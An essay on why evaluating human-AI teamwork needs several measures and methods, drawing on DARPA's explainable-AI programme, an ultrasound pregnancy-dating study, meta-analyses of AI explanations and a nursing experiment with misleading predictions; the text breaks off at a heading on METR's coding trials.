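# Why evaluating human-AI interaction takes several methods

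## The claim and its terms

Evaluating human-AI interaction means finding out how well a person and an AI system do a job together, which can differ considerably from how well either does it alone. Much of the thinking on how to do this comes from explainable AI (XAI), a term for both AI systems built to give users reasons for what they do and the field that studies them. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) argued that a person working with such a system forms a "complex cognitive system", and that this seems to require a multi-method evaluation. Their argument takes up two sentences near the end of the paper and depends on a model of how explanations should help people, as well as on several terms that need defining.

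A hospital case illustrates the terms. Sonographers, who operate ultrasound scanners, normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus and comparing the result with a growth chart. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to date pregnancies by eye from images of the fetal head, in three rounds of 65 images at least a day apart. The clinicians worked alone in the first round. In the second, they also saw an AI model's estimate, usually a range of about two weeks. In the third, they also saw an explanation of the estimate, which highlighted parts of the image and showed them beside similar parts of images from the model's training data.

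Whether this arrangement works depends on what the evaluator looks at. The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation, though with ten clinicians the second drop could easily be due to chance. The model alone erred by 9.4 days, so the clinicians still did worse than the model even with its help. Their confidence rose a little in each round, but their stated trust in the algorithm did not rise with the explanations and, if anything, fell slightly. Explanations cut two clinicians' errors by about a week each, while four clinicians did worse with them. The clinician whose error grew the most, by 4.6 days, reported that it was "interesting seeing visually how the AI concluded GA" (gestational age).

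### The DARPA model

Hoffman and colleagues wrote for the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency. Gunning (2016) introduced the programme to prospective bidders in a briefing, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which listed what users of opaque machine-learning systems want to know: why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds or fails, when to trust it, and how to correct it. Gunning had in mind users such as an intelligence analyst sifting a system's recommendations or an operator deciding which missions to give an autonomous drone.

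The research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). Eleven teams built explainable systems. A twelfth, led from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, where Hoffman works, supplied the psychology of explanation. It also helped the Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's evaluator, prepare a framework for testing the other teams' systems. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha hold that only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps its user, though they concede that an automatic score for explainability would be convenient. The programme's experiments had about 12,700 participants in total, according to slides from the US National Academies.

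The model that Hoffman's team supplied is a chain. A user gets some instruction in how to use the system and forms a first mental model from it. A mental model here is the user's understanding of how the AI works, when it fails and how it fits the task. The user then works with the AI, and its explanations refine that understanding. By hypothesis, explanations that are good and that satisfy the user lead to a good mental model, and a good mental model leads both to better performance and to appropriate trust. (Appropriate trust includes mistrust where the system deserves it.)

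In the ultrasound case, the chain would run roughly as follows. A sonographer learns from a demonstration video that the model compares new images with old ones. After a few dozen cases, the sonographer notices that on certain images the model matches a patch of skull that carries no useful information. The sonographer then starts to discount the estimate on those images and accept it on the others, and the errors shrink.

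Each step in the model has its own kind of measure. Gunning and Aha reproduce the model as a diagram in which tests of satisfaction, understanding and performance are attached to successive steps, and their list of measurement categories also includes trust and reliance.

| Step in the model | What the evaluator measures | A typical way to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation, judged on its own | Goodness | Researchers who did not build the system answer a yes/no checklist |
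| Explanation, as the user receives it | Satisfaction | Users rate it on a five-point scale after working with the system |
| User's mental model | Understanding | Users predict what the AI will do on new cases and say why |
| Performance | Success at the task | The evaluator counts correct results, or results per hour |
| Trust and reliance | Whether users know when to follow the AI | Users answer trust questions at intervals; the evaluator records whose advice they follow |

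The goodness and satisfaction questionnaires share most of their wording but differ in who answers them and when. Hoffman and colleagues treat explanation as an interaction, because what counts as an explanation depends on what the user already knows and wants to do. An explanation can therefore pass an outside expert's goodness checklist and still be of no use to the user.

*Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the revised journal version of the paper, is more critical of the chain. It calls the chain "deficient for a variety of reasons" as a psychological model and adds that people rarely make sense of a system in one pass. It keeps the chain mainly to show where an evaluator has to measure something.

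### Two versions of the claim

In 2018 Hoffman and colleagues advocated a "multimethod approach" because "the human-XAI interaction is a complex cognitive system". The 2023 article calls it a "multi-measure approach" and describes "the human-XAI work system", rather than the interaction, as the complex cognitive system. Both versions hedge by saying that the approach "seems mandated", and neither explains why a complex cognitive system would require it. Their funder had wanted several kinds of measures before they made this argument. Gunning's 2016 briefing asked for measures of satisfaction, mental models, task performance and trust, with correctability as "extra credit".

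The two changes of wording matter in different ways.

A multi-measure evaluation measures several things, while a multi-method evaluation collects its data in several different ways, so that the errors of one method do not affect every result. An evaluation can easily have several measures but only one method. If the sonographers fill in three questionnaires, on their satisfaction, trust and confidence, a sonographer who wants to be polite to the researchers will give higher scores on all three. An evaluation can also use several methods to measure one thing. An evaluator who cares only about understanding could have the sonographers draw a diagram of how the model works, predict its output on new images and talk through their reasoning in an interview.

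In the 2018 paper, "multi-method" mostly has this narrower sense. The term appears in a discussion of how to find out what a user understands, where the paper recommends more than one technique because their results disagree. In one experiment it cites, the people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were not better at predicting what it would do. In another, people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even wrong idea of how it worked. *Measures for explainable AI* keeps the recommendation for mental models, but its headline claim now requires only several measures, which could all be questionnaires. The 2018 wording is more demanding and probably the better standard for an evaluation.

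### What a complex cognitive system is

Neither version defines the phrase. It comes from cognitive systems engineering, a field that Erik Hollnagel and David Woods founded in the early 1980s to study people and machines at work. *Engineering Cognitive Systems* (2017) quotes their early definition, in which a cognitive system produces "intelligent action", meaning behaviour that pursues goals and draws on knowledge of the world. By 2005 they had dropped the emphasis on knowledge and symbols, and defined a cognitive system as one that changes its behaviour with experience in order to hold off disorder. Researchers at Linköping University put this more plainly, as a system that can control what it does. Both people and machines can be cognitive systems, and when they work together they make up a joint cognitive system. The term is still used, for example in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction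 (HC-HAII)* (2025), which applies it to a driver and an onboard AI that share the driving.

Hollnagel and Woods wanted researchers to focus more on what the joint system achieves and how it stays in control, and less on how its parts communicate. Woods still works this way. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues had 462 nursing students and nurses judge which patients were heading for an emergency. Neither the participants nor the algorithm did better across all cases, and their joint performance varied widely with the quality of the algorithm's prediction in each case.

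A second root is distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can spread across several people and their tools. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) recounts the study behind it, in which Edwin Hutchins watched the crew of a US Navy ship work out its position. Ten people took part, and no single person could be said to have determined the ship's course. According to the same article, a problem's complexity depends on how many variables it has and how much the state of the others affects each one's behaviour.

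Together, these give a workable definition of a complex cognitive system as one whose perceiving, reasoning and deciding are spread over interacting parts that adapt to one another. For example, the explanations in the ultrasound study made one of the ten clinicians "lose interest in what the algorithm thought", so in the third round the clinician stopped revealing its predictions. The clinician's agreement with the model fell from 97% of images to 69%, and their error grew by 4.4 days. The explanations were meant to support the model's advice but led the clinician to stop reading it, an effect that no test of the model alone would have shown. On a strict reading, though, the study had only half of the mutual adaptation in the definition, because the clinicians adapted to the model but the model was fixed.

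This history also explains the second change of wording. An interaction happens between the parts of a system, so it is a little odd that the 2018 paper calls the interaction itself a system. A human-AI work system is the people, the AI and the task setting, treated as one unit that does the work, which is much closer to what Hollnagel and Woods meant. The new term also broadens what an evaluator has to look at. Hoffman and colleagues point out that an AI that increases efficiency may make for an unhappy workplace, and they suggest measuring how easily users can steer and correct the system.

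The DARPA model differs from Hollnagel and Woods's joint-systems view on one point. It puts the user's understanding at its centre, whereas the joint-systems view plays down what goes on inside the system's parts. A strict follower of the joint-systems view could accept that the work system is complex and cognitive and still see little need to measure mental models.

### Kinds of measure, and thresholds

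An outcome measure records what the work system achieved. In the ultrasound study this is the mean absolute error, the average gap in days between the clinician's estimate and the true gestational age.

A process measure records how the result came about. Nicolson and colleagues used the weight of advice, which shows how far a person moved toward the AI:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{AI's estimate}}$$

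A clinician who first estimates 200 days, sees the AI's estimate of 220 and changes to 210 scores 0.5. A score of 0 means that the clinician kept the original estimate, and 1 means that the clinician adopted the AI's. The average was 0.65 when clinicians saw only the AI's estimate and 0.71 when they also saw explanations, not a significant difference.

The weight of advice measures reliance, which is what a user does with the AI's output. Trust is an attitude, which evaluators usually measure by asking users to rate it on a scale. Nicolson and colleagues based their trust questionnaire on one by Hoffman's team. Heavy reliance can be a mistake, so the more useful notion is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. It is not obvious what counts as right for an estimate in days, so Nicolson and colleagues compared the AI's estimate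 with the clinician's unaided one. Moving toward the AI's estimate counted as appropriate if it was closer to the truth, and staying put counted as appropriate if it was further away. By that test, the clinicians relied on the model appropriately for 66% of images without explanations and 69% with them, again with no significant change.

A mental-model measure records what the user understands about the AI. For example, researchers could show the sonographers a new image, ask them to predict the model's output, explain their prediction and rate their confidence in it, then compare their answers with the actual output. This takes more work than reading off an error rate, so researchers may be tempted to use a surrogate, a measure that stands in for one that is harder to get. Hoffman and colleagues suggest testing the mental models of 10 to 12 participants and, if the results are consistent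 with performance, using performance as the surrogate in later studies. Mental-model measures are also prone to reactivity, which means that measuring people changes them, because explaining a system aloud tends to improve a person's understanding of it.

To judge from these numbers whether a result is good enough, an evaluator needs a threshold, the point on a measure at which performance counts as acceptable. Hoffman and colleagues call this a "metric" and illustrate it with two surgeons. A specialist in carpal tunnel syndrome, a common wrist complaint, who succeeds in fewer than 90% of operations "might well be in trouble", but a spinal surgeon who succeeds in 90% would be considered a miracle worker. Both are measured by their success rate, but the threshold depends on the application. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that their 2018 paper covers measures rather than metrics, despite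 its title; the 2023 title corrects this.

They write that thresholds "come from policy". An average error of 14.3 days might be acceptable for a rough first look at a pregnancy but far too large for deciding when to induce labour, and further measurement can't show which use a hospital intends. A composite score, a single number calculated from several measures by a stated rule, also needs a threshold, and someone has to choose the rule.

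## Whether a complex system needs more than one measure

Hoffman and colleagues go from "complex cognitive system" to "multimethod approach" in a single sentence, without giving the steps in between. The argument below is one possible reconstruction of those steps. They did not write it themselves, but remarks in their papers support several of its premises.

1. Different processes can lead a work system to the same outcome.
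2. A part of the system can change without the outcome changing at once.
3. The system serves several goals, and a gain on one can mean a loss on another.
4. The people, and sometimes the AI, adapt to each other and to their circumstances.
5. The evaluator wants to know something that depends on these facts, such as why the system did well or whether it will keep doing well.
6. So the evaluator needs more than one measure.

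The premise about what the evaluator wants to know is easy to overlook, and calling a system complex does not establish it. The other premises support different kinds of measurement, and some also hold for very simple systems.

If different processes can give the same outcome, an evaluator who wants to know which one occurred has a reason to measure the process as well as the outcome. This applies to simple systems too. A pupil can get a sum right through two mistakes that cancel out, and the teacher has to see the working to find out.

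If parts of a system can change before the outcome does, the evaluator has a reason to monitor those parts, because someone tracking only the outcome will notice a problem late or not at all.

A system with conflicting goals, such as efficiency and a contented workforce, needs several outcome measures. This is separate from measuring process. But even a simple system can need more than one outcome measure. If a kettle boils quickly but wastes electricity, evaluating it requires measuring both its speed and its electricity use.

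Adaptation is mainly a reason to measure again later, and an evaluator could use the same measure each time. Hoffman and colleagues describe a user who justifiably trusts an image classifier and then sees it make a mistake that no human would make. The user starts to doubt everything the classifier does, and may return to a sensible level of trust after more explanations and experience. One accuracy score for the whole period would average over these changes. Repeated scores might show a dip and a recovery, but the evaluator would need some record of the user's trust or reliance to know what caused them.

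A system's complexity does not by itself show that evaluating it takes more than one measure. The human body is far more complex than a sonographer with a computer, yet researchers can establish that a drug reduced deaths by counting the deaths in two randomly assigned groups. *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (Cartwright, 2011) explains the logic of these randomised controlled trials (RCTs). In an ideal trial, the groups are alike in everything that affects the outcome apart from the treatment, including factors nobody has thought of. Only the treatment can then explain a difference between the groups, however complex the body is.

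In *A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions*, the UK's guidance on evaluating complex health programmes, Skivington, Matthews and colleagues (2021) make a more careful argument from complexity. They illustrate adaptation, one of the properties of complex systems they list, with a ban on multi-buy discounts for alcohol. Retailers responded by selling single items at the price each would have had in a multi-buy offer. They hold that an experiment with purely quantitative measures and no study of process is "rarely adequate" for complex interventions. But they accept that a randomised trial is the best design for some research problems, because they base their argument on the questions that decision-makers ask. Those who run health services want to know whether a programme is worth its cost, what else it will change and whether it will work in their own area, and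 an estimate of its average effect doesn't answer these questions.

Writers on human-AI collaboration often don't explain why a complex system needs more than one measure. In *Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Fragiadakis, Diou and colleagues (2024) move directly from calling the interaction "complex, dynamic, and reciprocal" to proposing a framework with many measures, which they had not yet applied in a real setting.

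### Two teams that both score 80

Suppose an AI answers 100 cases and gets 80 right. Team A always follows the AI and scores 80. Team B accepts 70 of the AI's 80 right answers and wrongly overrules the other 10. It also corrects 10 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, so it scores 80 too.

Then conditions change, and the AI is right on only 50 of 100 cases. Team A scores 50. If Team B keeps the same rates, it accepts 87.5% of the 50 right answers and corrects half of the 50 wrong ones, so it scores 43.75 + 25 = 68.75.

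More generally, let $p$ be the share of cases on which the AI is right, $a$ the share of its right answers that the team accepts and $c$ the share of its wrong answers that the team corrects. Then

$$\text{score} = a\,p + c\,(1-p)$$

For Team A, $a = 1$ and $c = 0$, so its score is $p$. For Team B, $a = 0.875$ and $c = 0.5$, so its score is $0.5 + 0.375p$.

| Cases the AI gets right, out of 100 | Team A's score | Team B's score |
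|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 68.75 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 95 | 95 | 85.6 |

The teams tie at 80 because their lines cross there. With a better AI, always following it is the better policy, so neither team is better with every AI. The two scores of 80 don't show how much each team depends on the AI. When the AI's accuracy drops by ten points, Team A loses all ten and Team B loses fewer than four.

Some additional measures would not have revealed this. One is the overall rate of appropriate reliance, which the ultrasound study used and which is 80% for both teams. Team A relies appropriately in the 80 cases where the AI is right and in none of the others. Team B does so in the 70 cases where it accepts a right answer and the 10 where it corrects a wrong one. The rate of agreement with the AI does differ, at 100% for Team A and 80% for Team B, but it doesn't show whether Team B's disagreements helped.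 The evaluator has to count separately how often each team accepts right answers and how often it corrects wrong ones.

Tracking these two rates would also reveal a change that doesn't show up in the score. Suppose an update makes the AI right on 90 cases out of 100, and Team B becomes less careful, keeping seven right answers in eight but correcting only one wrong answer in eight. Its score is $0.875 \times 90 + 0.125 \times 10 = 80$, the same as before. A manager who checks only the score would see no change, even though Team B has lost most of its ability to catch errors. If the AI then falls back to 50, Team B scores 50, no better than Team A.

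The figure of 68.75 depends on Team B's rates staying the same, and they may well change. The AI's new errors could be harder to spot than its old ones, or the team could lose faith in the AI and start overruling good answers. To judge this, an evaluator would want to know how Team B catches errors. If the team has learned that the AI misreads blurred images, it will probably keep catching errors caused by blur but miss others.

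### Did it work, why, and will it work elsewhere

An evaluator who asks whether a system worked in a particular setting may need only one outcome measure. If a clinic wants to know whether an AI reduced its sonographers' errors in dating pregnancies last year, a fair comparison of the average error with and without the AI is enough, and a trust questionnaire would not help answer the question. Similarly, according to *The analysis and reporting of multiple outcomes in mental health trials*, the CONSORT 2010 guidelines recommend that researchers name a single primary outcome in advance, though the choice is hard when a treatment has several parts with different aims.

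Such a comparison does not show why the system worked. Kohavi (2016) makes this point in slides on online experiments ("which variant won, not why") and gives the example of James Lind, the naval surgeon who tested treatments for scurvy. Only two of the 559 pages in Lind's treatise on the disease describe the experiment. The rest discuss other treatments, such as bloodletting and rubbing the belly with warm olive oil.

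A failed nutrition programme shows what a further measure can add. *Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright, 2012) describes a project funded by the World Bank in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which combined feeding and health measures with lessons for pregnant mothers on nourishing their children. Malnutrition fell, and the bank's evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the area. A project in Bangladesh copied the model, but after six years malnutrition was as common in the areas with the project as in those without it.

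Carers in the project areas knew more about looking after children than carers elsewhere, so the lessons had taught them at least something. The main failure therefore probably lay somewhere between what the carers knew and what the children ate. The outcome alone could not have shown this, because poor lessons or lessons that nobody attended could have led to the same result. Measuring the carers' knowledge did not explain the failure, but it helped the evaluators narrow their search for the cause.

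A system that works in one setting may not work in another. Cartwright distinguishes "it works somewhere", "it works in general" and "it will work for us", and argues that a randomised trial is especially good only for establishing the first. A policy normally needs other factors in place to have any effect. For example, paying mothers to take their children to a clinic does nothing where there is no clinic. In Cartwright's algebra, the average effect in a trial is the size of the change the researchers made multiplied by the average of $b$, which represents all these supporting factors. The trial gives that average for its participants, but another population will usually have a different mix of factors and so a different effect.

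The two teams fit this pattern. Imagine that a hospital trains people who work like Team A to check the AI as Team B does. The change in their score, as a share of all cases, is

$$c\,(1-p) - (1-a)\,p = 0.5 - 0.625\,p$$

The first term is the gain from the errors they now correct, and the second is the loss from the right answers they now overrule. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the change is zero, and a trial would correctly show that the training made no difference. The same training adds almost 19 points with an AI that is right half the time and subtracts more than nine with one that is right 95% of the time. A second hospital would need the two rates and its own AI's accuracy to use the first hospital's trial, because the result of "no effect" alone would mislead it.

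### One decision, one criterion

One objection to using several measures is that a decision-maker eventually needs a single criterion. A hospital either buys the system or doesn't, and if the measures conflict, somebody has to decide which counts for more. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, say that companies testing changes to their websites should ideally combine their measures into one overall criterion. In medicine, older UK guidance, summarised in *Strengthening causal inference from randomised controlled trials of complex interventions*, similarly favours combining varied outcomes into a single measure such as the quality-adjusted life-year, which counts years of life weighted by health.

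The objection is right that a decision needs a single criterion, but using one does not reduce the amount of measuring. Calculating quality-adjusted life-years, for example, requires measuring both length of life and health. A single criterion combines several measures, and evaluators still have to choose which ones to include.

It is also easy to pick a bad criterion and not notice. Kohavi (2012) reports that a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, presumably because people had to search again and the advertisements looked better than the results. By either measure the bug looked like a success, so Bing needed other information to know that it wasn't. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, Bing's overall criterion now weighs revenue against measures of users'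 experience, such as how often they come back. Even companies that use one criterion track other measures too. Dmitriev and colleagues (2017) report in *A dirty dozen* that Microsoft's teams also watch "guardrail" measures, such as page load time, which are poor signs of success but which a new feature must not seriously harm.

Personnel psychologists met the same difficulty decades ago when they tried to check whether hiring tests pick good workers. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes Robert Thorndike's idea of an "ultimate criterion", the complete final goal of selecting or training someone. Nobody can measure that directly, so every criterion in use is an approximation. Comparing a criterion with other measures is one way to find out how good an approximation it is.

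### A broader outcome test

A more serious objection is that one score from one test is too little, but the remedy is a better outcome test. On this view, an evaluator who tests both teams on ordinary cases, rare cases and cases where the AI has got worse can tell the teams apart from the outcomes alone.

The example of the two teams actually helps this objection. Team B scores 80 when the AI is right on 80% of cases and 68.75 when it is right on half, which gives two equations:

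$$0.8a + 0.2c = 0.8 \qquad 0.5a + 0.5c = 0.6875$$

Their only solution is $a = 0.875$ and $c = 0.5$. An evaluator who knew the AI's accuracy in each test could work out both of Team B's rates without recording whose advice anyone followed.

However, the calculation assumes that Team B behaves the same way in both tests. If the team notices that the AI has got worse and starts checking more carefully, its rates will be different in the second test, and two equations can't determine four unknowns. Adaptation of this kind is a reason to measure process directly.

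The evaluator also has to know which rare cases to include, and which cases where the software or conditions have changed. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that human-AI teams tend to fail in rare situations, often involving subtle interactions that are hard to foresee. Small software updates can have unexpected effects, and conditions can come to differ from those in the AI's training data. If a type of case occurs once in a thousand, an evaluator who waits for it to turn up needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Rare cases may also be disproportionately important. *Measures for explainable AI* raises the possibility that once a work system reaches 95% performance, the remaining errors are the more damaging ones. An evaluator can deliberately add rare cases to the test, and information on how the team spots errors is probably the best guide to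 which ones to add.

The National Academies give the example of an AI that detects diabetic eye disease. It was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, and researchers discovered why only by studying the clinics. An outcome test in those clinics would have caught the failure, but the developers wouldn't have learned from it what to change.

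Researchers need to know why something works, even after many successful tests. Cartwright compares extrapolating from many trials to inferring the colour of the next swan from the swans seen so far. That inference requires a large, varied sample of swans and some reason to think that colour is consistent from one swan to the next. Magnets attract metal almost everywhere, and people can rely on this because they partly understand how magnets work. Many social and medical effects depend on a local mix of causes, so they are much less likely to hold elsewhere.

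A broad outcome test can replace the other measures for predicting performance when the conditions of use are known and stable and test cases are easy to obtain. This might be true of a team that sorts the same kinds of parcel every day.

### More measures, more error

Every added measure gives an evaluator another chance to find an effect that isn't there. If five independent measures each carry a 5% risk of such a false alarm, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. With ten measures it is about 40%. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence on each measure, but that makes them more likely to miss real effects.

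Detailed measures also often rest on fewer cases. Team B's overall score comes from 100 cases, but its correction rate comes from only the 20 that the AI got wrong. Ten corrections out of 20 are consistent with a true rate from about 30% to 70%. If the AI is right on half the cases, Team B's expected score could be from about 59 to 79, even if its other rate is known exactly. That whole range is clearly above Team A's 50, but it shows that the estimate of 68.75 is much less precise than its decimal places suggest.

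The usual reply is to name one measure in advance as the test of success and use the others, with less confidence, to explain the result. This prevents most of the false alarms, because the evaluator no longer declares success whenever any of ten measures improves. It doesn't solve the problem of having few cases, which can only be fixed by adding more, including more in which the AI is wrong.

Extra measures can also reduce error if they come from different methods. Politeness may inflate every rating the sonographers give, but a log of which estimates they changed would not share that bias. If the log and the ratings conflicted, the evaluator would know to check for possible bias. The objection therefore applies most to adding measures of the same kind.

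It is also a good reason to be selective, and so is the time that measuring takes from participants. One of the recommendations in Hoffman's own slides on buying AI systems (Hoffman, 2022) is "Avoid trying to measure everything." Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) argue in *"Minimum Necessary Rigor" in empirically evaluating human–AI work systems* that an assessment has to be efficient as well as effective.

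### What is left of the claim

The claim still holds in a weak form. An evaluator who wants to explain a work system's results, or predict them under changed conditions, usually needs at least one measure besides the overall outcome, and should choose one that distinguishes between the explanations that matter. This is also true of simple systems, but a complex system's outcome is more likely to have several plausible explanations, and they are harder to rule out in advance.

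An evaluator needs to measure both outcome and process, repeatedly and by more than one method, when people will keep using a system while the AI, the cases and their own habits change in ways that nobody can fully list beforehand. This applies to a hospital that uses an AI to date pregnancies for years, but not to a researcher running a single test on 65 images. The evaluator needs several methods less because the system is complex than because every method has its own errors. It is harder to say whether the evaluator must also measure users' understanding, because that depends on how well their understanding predicts what they will do in new cases.

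## Measuring what the human and the AI achieve together

Most evaluations start with the outcome. The evaluator has to choose a measure and a baseline to compare it with. The baseline deserves at least as much thought as the measure, because the same score can support quite different claims depending on the baseline.

### Choosing an outcome measure

Accuracy fits tasks where each case has a right answer that the evaluator can find out. It works less well when some errors do more harm than others. A screening team's accuracy falls by the same amount whether it misses a cancer or recalls a healthy patient, so the evaluator would want to count misses and false alarms separately.

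Completion time is a suitable measure when work has to reach a fixed standard, because teams then differ mainly in how long they take. Software is often like this, because a project's maintainers won't accept new code until it passes review. If the standard isn't fixed, a faster team may just be doing worse work, so the evaluator also needs to measure quality.

A third option is to set a threshold, say nine right out of ten, and count how many cases a new user works through before meeting it. Hoffman and colleagues like this measure because it puts different explainable systems on a "level playing field", and because it leads the evaluator to ask why some people take so long. It suits explanations particularly well, since they may mainly help people learn faster. Suppose users who see explanations reach the threshold after 30 cases and other users after 60, and both groups then do equally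 well. An accuracy test at case 100 would show no difference between them.

Controllability is the extent to which a user can get the results they intend from given inputs or conditions. Correctability is how easily the user can bring the AI's output back into line with the facts or with the user's own judgement. Both measures suit systems that work over many steps, such as a drone flying a mission or an agent writing a program. Hoffman and colleagues do not say how to measure either, but an evaluator could set users a target and count how often they get the AI to reach it, or plant an error and time how long they take to correct it. However, their definition of correctability accepts the user's judgement as a standard, so an AI that defers to a mistaken user would score well. Checking the corrections against the facts, where possible, is safer.

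Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the "most powerful and direct" test may be how hard it is to get people to adopt the system. They cite early medical diagnosis programs. The developers found that doctors would not accept a diagnosis without an explanation, so they built the first systems that explained themselves. Adoption reflects nuisances that a short test can miss, such as extra typing. But people also adopt tools that don't help them, and Hoffman and colleagues concede that a shallow explanation may be enough to persuade many users. Adoption is probably better evidence of what people want than of how well they perform.

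### Choosing a comparison

An evaluator can test the person alone, the AI alone, the two together, and the two together without the AI's explanations. The evaluator learns something different from comparing each pair of results, as the average errors in the ultrasound study illustrate.

| Comparison | Claim it can support | Average error in the ultrasound study |
|---|---|---|
| Both together, against the person alone | The AI helps the people who use it | 14.3 days against 23.5 |
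| Both together, against the AI alone | The person adds something to the AI | 14.3 days against 9.4 |
| Both together, with and without explanations | The explanations help | 14.3 days against 15.7 |
| The person alone, against the AI alone | One would do the job better without the other | 23.5 days against 9.4 |

The easiest test for a person and an AI together is to outperform the person alone. Anyone who copies a more accurate AI will improve, even without understanding it, so passing this test is weak evidence of good teamwork and no evidence that explanations help. Hoffman and colleagues suggest a more practical test, comparing the new system with current practice. If a hospital already uses other software, the baseline should be its staff using that software rather than working unaided.

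The comparison with the AI alone is much harder to pass. A team is complementary if it beats whichever of its members does better alone:

$$\text{complementary gain} = \text{team's score} - \max(\text{person's score},\ \text{AI's score})$$

In the ultrasound study the gain was negative, since the team's average error was 4.9 days larger than the model's. The hospital may still need clinicians to take responsibility or to catch a rare disaster that a test of 65 images would not include, but it could not use average accuracy to justify keeping them.

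Only comparing results with and without explanations can show whether an improvement comes from the explanations themselves. Hoffman and colleagues suggest running the system with its explanations "somehow hobbled". The rest of the system has to stay the same. In the ultrasound study, the explanations always came in the third round, so practice might account for some of the small improvement.

### What explanations add to a prediction

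Many experiments have now made these comparisons. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In all of them, people sorted cases into categories, and Haag measured performance as the share they sorted correctly. Haag left out studies in which the same people worked under several conditions, to keep the effects of practice out of the results.

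The results are standardised mean differences, meaning the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If people's accuracy typically varies by ten percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 means the two groups' averages differ by five points.

Across 4,589 participants, people who had an AI's predictions with explanations did better than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with help would be ahead of about 70% of those without it. Across 7,706 participants, people with predictions and explanations did better than people with predictions alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16), which on the same assumption would put the average person with explanations ahead of about 54% of those without them. Most of the benefit therefore seems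 to come from the prediction. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give the prediction's exact share, because the two averages come from partly different sets of studies.

Even the overall effect of 0.09 may be too high, because studies with a higher risk of bias found larger effects. Haag rated each study's risk based on problems such as unclear randomisation or the exclusion of participants after the fact. Explanations added 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15), which is compatible with no effect. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), an earlier and smaller version of the analysis, also found an effect of 0.09, so adding more studies has barely changed the estimate.

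The kind of explanation made no clear difference either. Explanations that show which features of a case drove the prediction added 0.11, similar examples added 0.07, and counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the prediction, subtracted 0.02. These differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suspects that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type, which is plausible, but the analysis did not test it.

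This counts against the DARPA model but doesn't refute it. Many of the explanations may have been poor, and Haag looked only at accuracy. Explanations might still save time or help people learn. The analysis also doesn't compare the teams with the AI working alone, so it can't show whether any of them were complementary.

A near-zero average could also result from opposite effects that cancel out, as in the example of the two teams. Explanations may help people reject wrong predictions but make them doubt right ones.

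### When the AI is wrong

The nursing experiment by Woods, Dane Morey and Mike Rayo shows how much an average can hide. They published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and described it for general readers in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants, all but 12 of them students, each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient on a ten-point scale. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

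The participants worked under four conditions: with no AI, with the AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes marking the relevant data in the patient's record, and with both. When the AI's predictions were most correct, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse.

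Performance can fall by more than 100% because the baseline is how well participants told the two kinds of patient apart without AI. Suppose unaided nurses rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of three points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8. A 108% decline would turn it into −0.24, so the nurses would be slightly more worried about the patients who were not in danger.

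Now suppose that a hospital's AI is at its best on nine patients in ten and at its most misleading on the tenth. Taking the middle of each range, the average change is

$$0.9 \times 60\% - 0.1 \times 108\% \approx +43\%$$

A reported average improvement of 43% would be accurate, but for one patient in ten the nurses' judgement would have become useless or worse. On these figures, the average effect stays positive until the AI is misleading on more than about 36% of patients. Real predictions also fall between the two extremes, so this example exaggerates the contrast, but a more gradual mix would have the same problem. The evaluator therefore has to report results separately for good, mediocre and bad predictions, as Morey, Rayo and Woods recommend.

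Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would have been misleading in a different way. Unaided nurses found some cases easy that the algorithm struggled with, but they got those cases wrong too when they saw misleading predictions. Separate tests would have missed this and suggested that the two would complement each other well. Adding the AI's notes to a prediction made no significant difference. Rayo says in Ohio State University's account that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

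The experiment is a limited guide to hospital care. Few of the participants were qualified nurses, and they rated their concern rather than deciding on treatment. With ten cases, the results at the extremes must also come from very few patients, however many people judged them. The size of the collapse could well differ elsewhere, but an average can hide such a collapse whichever patients are studied, because of how averages are calculated.

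### METR's coding trials

Work by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, shows how time can become hard to measure even in a randomised experiment, though time looks easier to measure than clinical judgement.

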